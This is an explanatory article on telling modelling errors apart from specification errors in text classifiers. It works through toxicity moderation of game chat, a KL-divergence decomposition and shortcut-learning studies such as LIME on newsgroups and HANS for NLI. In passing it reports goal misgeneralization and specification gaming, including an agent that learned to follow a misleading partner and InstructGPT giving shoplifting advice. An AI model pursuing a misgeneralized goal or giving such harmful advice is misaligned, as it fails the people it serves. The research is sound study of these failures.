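# Modelling errors and specification errors in text classification, and how explanations tell them apart

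## How a text classifier gets its task

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of text into categories from a fixed list. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, and online games use them to catch abuse in chat. The category that the program assigns to a text is called the text's label. A label may be wrong because the program learned its task badly, or because it learned a different task from the one its users intended, and learned it well. Users can't tell which from the label alone. Researchers have several ways of explaining why a program gave a particular label, and some of these explanations can sometimes separate the two causes.

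In *Dota 2*, an online game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base and type short messages as they play. *CONDA* (Weld, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of about 45,000 chat messages from the game, gives "kill the fucking helicopter" as an example of a non-toxic message. The player is swearing at something in the game, presumably the flying machine that one of its characters pilots, and not at anybody in the chat. Suppose a moderation model labels the message toxic, and the player loses the right to chat for a day.

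Mistakes like this can add up. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025), a progress report from the operator of a different game, reports more than 8 million warnings and 8.3 million penalties for voice chat, text chat and usernames since the release of *Black Ops 6* about a year earlier. If 1% of those penalties were based on a wrong label, that would be 83,000 penalties.

### From probability to label

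A classifier first computes a probability for every label on the list, say 0.83 for "toxic" and 0.17 for "not toxic" for the helicopter message, and a separate rule then chooses a label. The simplest rule picks the label with the highest probability, but moderators often prefer a threshold. Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. A score of 0.8 means about eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023) ran the service on game chat in *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* and counted lines that scored 0.7 or higher as toxic.

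The model gives the helicopter message a 0.83 probability of being toxic, so the message is labelled toxic at that threshold but would pass at 0.9. A badly placed threshold can therefore cause a wrong label by itself, but this is fairly easy to spot from the score and can be fixed by moving the threshold. It is harder to find out how the model arrived at 0.83, which depends on how it received its task.

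### Labelled examples

In the older of two common settings, developers train a model on texts that human annotators have already labelled. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower a penalty, usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the annotator's label. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a text is about 0.11 if the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives it 0.1. If the same short message appears a hundred times and annotators labelled it toxic seventy times, the penalty is lowest when the model's probability for "toxic" is 0.7. Training therefore moves the model towards whatever labelling habits the annotators have, whether or not anybody wrote them down.

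Usually somebody has written the rules down. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how developers traditionally build safety classifiers. They sort thousands of examples into safe and unsafe under a written policy, and the classifier has to infer the policy from the differences between the two groups, without being given the policy itself. If a game's policy allows swearing at a helicopter, for instance, such a classifier could learn this only from examples. If few of the examples show harmless swearing, a shortcut such as "any swear word means toxic" will fit them almost as well as the real policy.

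### Prompts

The newer setting starts from a language model, which assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, applies the same penalty to an enormous body of writing, with the next word in place of the human's label. In *Interpretation Errors*, a doctoral thesis on how people misread what such models do, Holtzman (2023) stresses that pretraining estimates which continuations are likely, given the training text, and that nobody designed the result for a specific purpose. Developers then usually add instruction tuning, which continues the training on instructions paired with suitable responses. They often also add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer human raters prefer.

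After that, a user can set the model a task by describing it in a prompt, which also contains the text to classify. Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, did this for chat on the streaming site Twitch. Their prompt gave a language model called Phi4 the site's own definitions of harmful messages and the previous ten seconds of chat, and asked for a yes or a no. A second prompt sorted the messages that got a yes into categories such as bullying or swearing. Fuchs and colleagues supplied no labelled examples, which makes this zero-shot classification. The model still assigns a probability to every possible next word, not only "yes" and "no", so it can give an answer that is neither. Fuchs and colleagues had to set a few such answers aside.

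Prompting is attractive because an operator can change the rule by editing a paragraph. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a policy and a text as inputs, so the operator can revise the policy without retraining the model. But how a model interprets a prompt also depends on its training. Before an operator types the word "toxic", the model has already been trained on many documents and rated answers that define toxicity or give examples of it. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, argue that this leaves the model with a concept of its own, which may not match the definition in the prompt.

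There is also no single correct concept of toxicity for the model to have learned. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), a plain-language account of the same work, gives the example "you are awful at this". In an online game, the message might well be toxic, since it insults another player. Under a rule about hate speech it might not be, since it does not target a protected group. The operator's prompt is therefore only part of what sets a prompted model's task, because the model interprets the prompt using everything it learned before.

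### Who writes, who labels and by what rule

In both settings, labelled texts come from a chain of events called a generative process. Someone writes a message, and someone else labels it using a rule and the context available to them. The term "generative" does not imply that a machine wrote the text.

For the helicopter message, the writers were *Dota 2* players in a match, and the annotators were players too. Weld and colleagues first tried four players and two non-players as annotators, but the non-players knew too little about the game and its slang, so only players labelled the full set. The annotators had to consider the earlier conversation before choosing a label. They were to use the toxic labels only for messages meant to insult or humiliate others, or to make them want to leave, and to put curses "NOT targeted at others" under a harmless heading, "other". They generally counted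 "ez", short for "easy", as toxic even though it contains no rude word, because players type it to belittle the opposing side.

Changing one link in the chain may change the label. Fuchs and colleagues' prompt includes the Twitch definitions, which list swear words as a separate category, whether or not they are aimed at anyone. Under that rule the helicopter message is toxic, and an annotator who labelled it toxic would be following the rule correctly.

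A classifier's task also depends on how annotators' votes are combined. Yang and colleagues, in a project with the games company Ubisoft, had three people label every line of chat from two other games. The annotators had all played the game in question within the past year, for at least 16 hours against other people. They could see all the earlier chat from a match but none of the events in the game, so an annotator who saw the helicopter message would have had to guess whether a helicopter was in play. Each line got the label chosen by the majority, and ties went to the most severe category. If one annotator took the message for a threat, another for general offensiveness and the third for harmless talk, the dataset would record a threat, even though two of the three had chosen other labels.

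### Intended, specified and modelled

The intended process, I, is the way of producing texts and labels that the user has in mind. It determines which label the user would call correct. The user is whoever deploys the classifier, which here means the game's operator, not the player who typed the message. Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) describes part of one such process, in which moderation is supposed to leave "competitive spirit" alone and act against harassment and derogatory language. An operator with that aim would presumably want the helicopter message left alone.

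The specified process, written S, is the one the model received through its training data and objective, or through a prompt interpreted in light of earlier training. It may differ from what the user had in mind. Suppose the operator rents a ready-made toxicity score instead of building a classifier. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. That definition suits comments on a news article, but it makes no exception for players shouting at helicopters. By renting the score, the operator adopts an S that someone else chose. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026, so everyone who relied on it has to choose a replacement and, knowingly or not, a new S.

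The model distribution, M, is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the labels for a text, here the 0.83 and 0.17. Training moves M towards S, but M can still differ from S. Holtzman gives two reasons why this happens in language models, and both seem to apply to classifiers. There is never enough data to determine the underlying process completely, and each type of model learns some patterns more easily than others, which skews the result systematically.

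The helicopter message can get the wrong label in two ways. If the annotators marked such messages harmless, as the operator wished, but the model did not learn this, then S matches I but M does not match S, and the wrong label is a modelling error. If the annotations or the prompt instead specified that every swear word is toxic, and the model reproduced that rule accurately, then M matches S but S does not match I, and the wrong label is a specification error.

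Holtzman thinks people are too quick to assume a modelling error, where the model is doing what they wanted, only poorly. More often, on this view, their specification was wrong and the model is "simply doing something else entirely". How often this is true of moderation models is an empirical question, and a label without an explanation doesn't help answer it.

### Explanations and repairs

An explanation here is any account of why the model gave a label. Some explanations pick out influential words, for instance by deleting "fucking" from the helicopter message and checking how far the probability of "toxic" falls. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) describes LIME and SHAP, which find influential words by fitting a simpler model to the original one's behaviour. Other explanations point to training texts. The tool in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026),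 for example, searches a language model's training documents for those most similar to the user's prompt. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information, such as whether a curse has a human target, from the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes on its way to an output.

A language model can also state its reasons in ordinary sentences. These explanations are the easiest to read and perhaps the easiest to trust too much, because they are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation that led to the decision, as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) warns. An explanation is called faithful if it correctly reports what the output depended on, even if it sounds odd.

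The operator who finds the helicopter message among the toxic ones needs an explanation mainly to know what to repair. After a modelling error, the labels already follow the right rule, so the operator needs a better model or more data, perhaps more labelled messages in which players swear at objects, or a longer stretch of earlier chat as input. After a specification error, these remedies don't help, or they do harm. Ten thousand more messages labelled under a rule against all swearing would most likely raise the probability of "toxic" for the helicopter message from 0.83 towards 1. The operator has to change the labels or the instructions instead. If that isn't possible, the operator can keep the tool but treat a high score only as a sign of swearing, and have a person decide whether anyone was the target.

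## The two errors defined

The intended process, the specified process and the model all assign probabilities to labels, so the three can be compared on a single text.

Let x be a text and y a label. I(y|x) is the probability that the intended process attaches y to x. S(y|x) is the same probability for the specified process, and M(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to y given x.

The intended process gives probabilities, even though the operator presumably thinks that a message either is toxic or isn't, because x contains only what the classifier receives, and the same words can come from different situations. In most matches, a player who types "kill the fucking helicopter" means the machine. In a few, the player may have spent the whole game abusing the teammate who flies it, and the message continues that abuse. If the operator, knowing everything about each match, would call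 one in five of these messages toxic, then I(toxic|x) is 0.2.

To turn the probabilities into labels, we take the most probable label under each of I, S and M. The model's label is wrong if it differs from the label under I. A wrong label is a modelling error if S gives the same label as I, and a specification error if S gives the same label as M.

A gap between S and I is not an error in itself. Suppose annotators would mark the helicopter message toxic 35% of the time and the operator would do so 20% of the time. Both processes still give the label "not toxic", and so does a model that follows S. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), which deals with far larger failures, treats objectives the same way. A criterion that differs from what people asked for is a consequential defect only if optimising it can lead to behaviour that violates their requirements.

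These names are not standard. In AI safety, the most similar scheme is in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which builds on earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. It separates the ideal objective, which designers have in mind, from the design objective, which they use to build the system, and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system does. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is called "outer misalignment" or specification gaming, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is called "inner misalignment" or goal misgeneralization. Goal misgeneralization is narrower than modelling error because it covers only systems that competently pursue some other goal. Modelling errors also include those of a classifier that labels long messages more or less at random.

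*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses "misspecification" for the gap between what a designer intended and implemented, but includes the training algorithm in the specification. A badly chosen algorithm would therefore be a misspecification in that paper's terms, but a source of modelling errors under the definitions above. Holtzman's term, "interpretation errors", places the fault with people instead of the model.

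### When both go wrong

Both errors can occur on the same message. Suppose the game's operator uses three labels, "harmless", "offensive" and "threat", and wants the helicopter message labelled "harmless". In the table, "S departs" means that S gives a different label from I, and "M departs" that M gives a different label from S.

| What departs | Label from I | Label from S | Label from M | Result |
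|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only M | harmless | harmless | offensive | wrong, a modelling error |
| Only S | harmless | offensive | offensive | wrong, a specification error |
| Both | harmless | offensive | threat | wrong, and neither repair is sure to be enough |
| Both, cancelling out | harmless | offensive | harmless | correct by luck |

Neither definition strictly covers the message labelled "threat", since each requires the other step to be sound. It seems best to record both faults. Training the model to follow S more closely would change the label to "offensive", which is milder but still wrong.

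A specification error is easy to miss when a modelling error cancels it, because the label comes out right and nobody complains. Suppose annotators marked every swear word as offensive, but the operator considers the message "kill the fkn helicopter" harmless. If "fkn" was not in its training data, the model might well label the message harmless, as the operator wants. If the developers then add chat containing many uses of "fkn", the model learns the annotators' rule properly and wrongly labels the message offensive. An audit that looked only at wrong labels would not have found the bad rule before the new data was added.

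With only two labels, the "threat" case can't occur. If S reverses the intended label and M reverses the specified one, the message ends up with the intended label again. Every wrong label in a two-label task is therefore either a modelling error or a specification error. But if I(toxic|x) is 0.2, S(toxic|x) is 0.48 and M(toxic|x) is 0.52, this counts as a modelling error under the definitions, even though the annotators' rule accounts for 0.28 of the 0.32 difference between I and M. The labels don't show this, so it is worth going back to the probabilities.

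### Measuring the distance

Suppose the operator tries a second model, which gives the helicopter message a 0.78 probability of being toxic instead of 0.83. I(toxic|x) is still 0.2, and the operator doesn't yet know how the annotators treated such messages.

If they marked them toxic 80% of the time, S(toxic|x) is 0.8. The model's output of 0.78 is very close to that, so the wrong label is a specification error. If they marked them toxic 20% of the time, S agrees with I and the same output is far from S, so the wrong label is a modelling error.

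A standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(I‖M) = Σ I(y|x) log [I(y|x) / M(y|x)]

The sum is over the labels. With natural logarithms, the result is measured in nats. It is zero if I and M are identical and positive otherwise.

The training penalty is the average of −log p. If the labels come from I, then KL(I‖M) is the model's average penalty minus the lowest average penalty that any model could achieve. But in training the labels come from S. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes a source distribution, which produced the training data, from a target distribution, which somebody wants to know about. Lowering the penalty on source data brings a model closer to the source, but closer to the target only to the extent that the two distributions are similar.

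To bring S into the formula, multiply and divide the fraction inside the logarithm by S(y|x):

I(y|x) / M(y|x) = [I(y|x) / S(y|x)] × [S(y|x) / M(y|x)]

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the divergence splits in two:

KL(I‖M) = KL(I‖S) + E_I[log S/M]

E_I is the average over labels drawn from I. The split works as long as S and M give some probability to every label possible under I. The first term measures how far the specified process is from the intended one. The second compares the model with the specified process on the labels the user would have wanted.

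If the annotators marked such messages toxic 80% of the time, the terms are:

KL(I‖S) = 0.2 log(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.2) = 0.832

E_I[log S/M] = 0.2 log(0.8/0.78) + 0.8 log(0.2/0.22) = −0.071

The two terms add up to 0.761. If the annotators agreed with the operator, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.761, so the total is again 0.761.

The two terms are not shares of the fault, because one of them is negative. If they were shares, 109% of the fault would lie with the specification and −9% with the model.

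The average penalties show where the minus sign comes from. On labels from I, the average penalty is 0.500 nats for the intended probabilities, 1.332 for the specified ones and 1.261 for the model's. Going from I to S adds 0.832, and going from S to M subtracts 0.071. The model fell short of the 0.8 it was trained towards, which happened to bring it closer to the operator's 0.2, so its penalty was slightly lower than a perfectly trained model's would have been.

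If the average were taken over labels from S, the second term would be the KL divergence KL(S‖M), which is never negative. Here KL(S‖M) is about 0.001, so the model is close to its specification.

When two departures cancel out, the terms can be large even though their total is zero. For example, the terms are 0.832 and −0.832 when S(toxic|x) is 0.8 and M(toxic|x) is 0.2. A second term near zero doesn't show that the model follows S, either. If S(toxic|x) is 0.8, the second term is also roughly zero for a model that puts the probability of "toxic" at about 0.0013, because that model is as far from I in one direction as S is in the other.

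A more familiar split in machine learning has the same complication. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes misspecification from three ways in which a trained model falls short of its objective. Approximation error arises because the model's design can't represent the best solution, estimation error because the training data are a finite and often biased sample, and optimisation error because training stops before it finds the best fit to that sample. The paper treats all three as non-negative. This is right for approximation and estimation error, which are distances from the best available solution, but optimisation error is measured from the best fit to the sample, which is not usually the best solution for new data. Developers often stop training early because a slightly worse fit to the sample does better on new data, and the optimisation error is then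 negative for much the same reason as the −0.071.

The numbers are also meaningful only if the model was supposed to match frequencies, and many language models are not. Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that lands heads more often than tails. Anyone who has to name one outcome should say heads every time, so a model trained to give correct answers should put all its probability on heads. In the same way, if annotators call a message toxic 80% of the time and training rewards only the most likely label, the training objective favours a probability of 1 for "toxic". The divergence from I would then be infinite, because the model gives no probability to a label that the operator would choose 80% of the time. For such a model, it makes more sense to compare labels than probabilities.

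### Errors that are neither

Suppose the annotators agree with the operator and the model has learned their habits perfectly, so that the probability of "toxic" is 0.2 under I, S and M. The model labels the helicopter message "not toxic". In one case out of five, the player was abusing a teammate, and the operator, who knows the full context, would call the label wrong.

This is irreducible error, which neither a better model nor a better specification will remove. Wagner and Abend describe the ideal case, in which a model recovers the source distribution exactly and a rule picks the most probable label. No classifier that works from the same text makes fewer mistakes on that distribution. In the penalties above, the irreducible part is the 0.500 nats that remain for the intended probabilities.

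How much error is irreducible depends on the input x. If the operator also gives the classifier the earlier chat from the match, the abusive player's messages will probably look different from everyone else's, and I(toxic|x) will move towards 0 or 1. One wrong label is therefore weak evidence of either a modelling error or a specification error. The operator needs to know how the intended process would usually label a text like this, given only the information the model had.

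Turing (1950), replying to the claim that machines cannot make mistakes, distinguished "errors of functioning" from "errors of conclusion". Errors of functioning happen when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently than its designers intended. Errors of conclusion can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output, as when it types a false sentence in English.

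Modelling errors and specification errors are both errors of conclusion, not errors of functioning. When a moderation model labels the helicopter message toxic, the chips have usually carried out every multiplication correctly, whether the annotators had the wrong rule or the model failed to learn the right one. An error of functioning would be something like a memory fault that corrupts one of the model's numbers after training, so that the computer no longer runs the model that the developers made.

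One of Turing's examples of an error of conclusion is close to a modelling error. He wrote that we must expect a machine that draws general conclusions from particular cases to go wrong occasionally. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) work out how often this happens with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from one another. They assume the training text contains no false statements, so the specification doesn't cause the errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

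They treat "garbage in, garbage out", where a model reproduces falsehoods from its training text, as a separate cause. For a user who wants true answers, these reproduced falsehoods are specification errors.

### Similar terms in software and statistics

Software engineers have long separated verification from validation. Slides from UC Irvine give Boehm's 1984 definitions and reduce verification to the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation to "Am I building the right product?" A modelling error is roughly a failure of verification, since the model doesn't do what its specification requires, and a specification error is a failure of validation.

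AI safety researchers also distinguish verification from validation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) groups validation with specification, as the check that a specification meets the needs of users, developers or society. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, under verification. That seems too narrow for text classifiers, because explanations can also help with validation. If an explanation shows that the label "toxic" depended almost entirely on the word "fucking", the operator may realise that the annotators' rule was wrong.

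Conventional software often has a written specification, and engineers can check the program against it line by line. But a classifier's specification S is spread over thousands of labels, or over a prompt and the training behind it, so somebody has to reconstruct S before checking whether M follows it.

Specification error is quite different from misspecification in statistics, despite the similar name. The glossary of *Introduction to computational causal inference using reproducible Stata, R and Python code* (2020) defines a statistical model as a family of probability distributions that could describe how the data arose. A model is misspecified if that family leaves out the true distribution. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) uses the same definition for simulators, which are misspecified if no parameter setting reproduces the real process.

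A simple classifier that registers which words a message contains but ignores their order must give the same probability to "kill the helicopter, not you" and "kill you, not the helicopter". Even if the annotators labelled both correctly and the operator agrees with every label, the classifier can't tell the messages apart, however long it trains. A statistician would call it misspecified, but under the definitions above it makes a modelling error, because S matches I and M can't match S. The terms differ because statisticians specify a family of models, whereas the operator specifies a task.

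Kalai and colleagues give a similar example with trigram models, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. One prompt is "She lost it and was completely out of", and the other replaces "She" with "He". Both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after each. If that probability is p and the rest goes to "his mind", the model is wrong with probability 1 − p on the first prompt and p on the second, so its average error rate is one half whatever p is.

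Other fields also use similar terms, but for errors unrelated to whether a user asked for the right thing. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) uses "model error" for a mismatch between a physical process and the equations or computer program used to represent it, and counts this as a form of misspecification. In *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021), "specification errors" arise when researchers wrongly describe how other people's treatments affect a person's outcome.

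### Which process counts as S?

A serious objection to all of this is that people may be able to choose S to suit themselves, and S determines whether a wrong label is a modelling error or a specification error.

*Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017) presents the problem as an argument among fictional pupils. In January 2016, Google Translate began translating "Russia" from Ukrainian into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*, because some Ukrainians were using that name for Russia in their writing. One pupil says this wasn't an error, since the program followed its learning algorithm. Another replies that the real specification must have been to translate accurately. A third suggests that the answer depends on whether Google fixed the training data or the algorithm, and a fourth finds it strange that the fix should determine what had been wrong.

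Conventional software has the problem too. NASA's *SWE-055*, a handbook page on checking requirements, describes how the agency lost the Mars Climate Orbiter. A file of trajectory data was in English units, which met the requirements but violated the interface documentation, which called for metric units. An engineer who takes the requirements as the specification will conclude that the program was right and the specification was bad, while one who starts from the interface documentation will conclude that the specification was right and the program was wrong.

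For trained models, whether an error is a modelling error or a specification error can depend on whether S includes the training situations or only the rule for scoring them. Shah and colleagues describe a software agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. A partner that knew the order was often present during training, and the agent learned to follow it. When later paired with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it too and kept losing points.

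Shah and colleagues conclude that the specification was correct because every reward during training was correct. But the developers also supplied the training situations, in which following the partner worked very well. If S includes those situations, the error is at least partly in S. Including them seems better for text classifiers, since the choice of messages to label shapes the task as much as the labels do.

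Prompts make the choice harder. Suppose the operator's prompt states that only insults to other players are toxic, and the model still gives the helicopter message 0.78. If we read the prompt literally, S(toxic|x) is 0.2 at most, and this is a modelling error. But the model's earlier training may have tied the word "toxic" so closely to swearing that the prompt, interpreted in light of that training, amounts to an S(toxic|x) of 0.8, in which case this is a specification error.

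In practice, what a model has been trained to do can differ from what its prompt says. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards heads even when the prompt states that a coin is fair. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which the language model Gopher was prompted to give the value of an expression once it knew all the variables. The prompt also contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknown variables. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?" This is plainly a modelling error when judged against the instruction. The examples alone don't settle what to do when nothing is unknown, and all ten are consistent with asking at least one question before answering.

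Modelling errors are possible even if S includes everything the model learned earlier, because S depends on the text and ratings used in training, while M is the model that training produced. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Its training text probably doesn't support those answers. A likelier cause is that the model receives words in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, counts the letters reliably. The miscount is a modelling error whether S is the wording alone or the wording interpreted in light of the training.

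The best reply to the objection is to accept it and require every diagnosis to name its reference process. Nobody can check the claim "this is a specification error" until it names a reference, such as the annotators' labels. Two people who choose different references can still agree on all the facts, for example that the model gives 0.78, that the wording implies 0.2 and that the earlier training implies 0.8.

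Which reference is more useful depends on what a person can change. An operator who rents a language model can't alter its training, and may as well treat that training as part of S and rewrite the prompt. The model's developer can train it to follow wording more closely, so the wording alone may be the better reference for the developer. Both should choose a reference before looking for the cause of an error. Otherwise the operator can blame the model, and the developer the prompt, whatever the evidence.

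Naming a reference process doesn't always settle which error occurred, because facts about that process may be missing. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But the labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the model followed its specification. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labellers had been split. S would then be near 0.5 for such answers, and a few more ratings either way could decide whether the answer counts as a modelling error or a specification error.

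## When the training data defines a different task

A set of labelled texts is the easiest form of S to inspect, because anyone with the dataset can count how often a word appears with a label. In several well-known cases, researchers made these counts only after classifiers had learned patterns that no user would have wanted.

### Header words in the newsgroups

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to separate texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The texts came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups in which each message is labelled with the group it came from. The classifier received the words of each message but not their order. It correctly labelled 94% of the messages from the same collection that were held out of training.

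Ribeiro and colleagues then used LIME, their method for finding influential words, on single messages. For one message, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words come from the header, the lines above a message that record details such as where it was sent from, and have no connection to either belief. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

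The training penalty is lower for a model that uses such a word. A model that gives each group a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69 nats. A model that uses no words about God, but gives atheism a probability of 0.99 whenever a message contains "Posting", has an average penalty of only 0.06 nats on those messages.

The labels recorded which group each message came from, though a user would presumably have assumed that the classifier sorted messages by what they discussed. Header lines and people's names both help to predict the group. Without the headers, the classifier picked out the names of people who posted often. A message from a Christian who went to the atheism group to argue would also be labelled "atheism", whatever it said.

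To test the classifier on the task the user had in mind, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class. It labelled 57.3% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand. This version scored 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the held-out messages, so anyone who compared the two on held-out messages would have chosen the first version, even though it did worse on the web pages.

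The 94% is good evidence that M was close to S. It is harder to tell how much of the drop to 57.3% was due to headers and names, because web pages differ from newsgroup messages in other ways, and the second version still misclassified 31% of the web pages. Some of those errors may come from shortcuts that nobody removed, and others may be modelling errors.

More messages from the same groups would not have helped much, but people who knew the intended task were able to improve the classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited online workers with no expertise in machine learning, showed them LIME's explanations, and asked them to mark words the classifier should not use. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

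### Sentences written to order

The header words were visibly out of place. The shortcuts in natural language inference (NLI) are harder to spot because they are ordinary words in correctly labelled sentences. An NLI classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral".

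Two large datasets, SNLI and its successor MultiNLI (or MNLI), supplied most of the training data for this task in the late 2010s. In both, crowdworkers (people hired online for short tasks) wrote text to fit labels they were given. They saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked at the hypotheses the workers wrote. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypotheses were that there were "at least three people" there (entailment), that she was selling the sticks "to help provide for her family" (neutral), and that she was "not taking money" for them (contradiction).

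Such habits were common. For entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". For a neutral sentence, they added a reason or an adjective. For a contradiction, they used a negative word or wrote that somebody was sleeping, since sleeping contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photo captions used as premises were about dogs. The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of entailment.

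Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts. To measure them, they trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time. But it scored 67.0% on SNLI and between 52% and 54% on MultiNLI.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network on ten datasets. The network scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI, and on six of the ten it clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. One of the six contained hypotheses in which a program had replaced a word with a supposed paraphrase. Bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical, so bad grammar was a sign of "not entailed".

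A high score without the premise doesn't always mean that a dataset has artifacts, though. In another of the six datasets, the network correctly labelled "Experts were sentient" as true and the same claim about a campaign as false. Poliak and colleagues treat this as knowledge about the world, which a user might be happy for a classifier to have.

Classifiers given the premise also seem to have used the artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three classifiers given both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second.

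A classifier can learn a shortcut from data in which every label is correct. Gururangan and colleagues point out that artifacts don't make any particular example incorrect. The woman who is not taking money does contradict the premise, and S and I give that pair the same label. They differ over how often "not" goes with contradiction in general, which depends on how the workers came to write the sentences.

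### Counterexamples

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for shortcuts that involve both sentences. They suspected that classifiers assumed entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. They also considered two narrower versions of this rule and counted the pairs in the MNLI training set that supported or contradicted each version. Each row of the table includes the pairs in the rows below it.

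| Suspected rule: assume entailment if the hypothesis ... | Example where the rule fails | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

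The first rule is right for 89% of the pairs it covers, and its 261 exceptions make up less than one in a thousand training pairs. In 133 of these exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the first rule and handle those pairs with a second shortcut about negation.

McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers tested four classifiers trained on MNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was among the best at the time. All four were nearly perfect on the pairs where the rules worked, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% on the others, where guessing would have given 50%. BERT never got a pair right when the second sentence just swapped the subject and object of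 the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

The sentences were not too hard for people. Three linguists averaged 97%, and workers recruited online averaged 76%. The online workers did about equally well whether or not the rules gave the right answer.

Whether the mistakes on HANS are specification errors depends on the reference process. If S covers only how crowdworkers would label any pair they were given, then S mostly agrees with I on HANS, and the mistakes are modelling errors. If S also covers how crowdworkers choose which sentences to write, then S strongly links shared words to entailment. The classifiers learned that link, so the mistakes are specification errors. The second reading seems better here, as it did for chat messages.

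McCoy and colleagues asked a similar question, whether the architecture or the training set caused the errors, and found evidence for both. A classifier called SPINN, which receives the grammatical structure of each sentence, did better than two of the others on the two narrower rules. All three were trained on the same data, so the data must have contained some evidence against the shortcuts.

But the strongest evidence points to the data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of the MNLI training set, and retrained all four classifiers. Three did very well on HANS without any design changes. The exception was the Decomposable Attention model. Like the simple classifier in the earlier helicopter example, it has no information about word order, so its remaining mistakes on pairs that swap subject and object are modelling errors.

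Changing the training data can also create new shortcuts. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues left out passive sentences that entailed their hypotheses but kept many that didn't. BERT then got every example of the omitted kind wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise meant no entailment. Gururangan and colleagues warn that if developers delete every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

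### Do these cues still mislead models?

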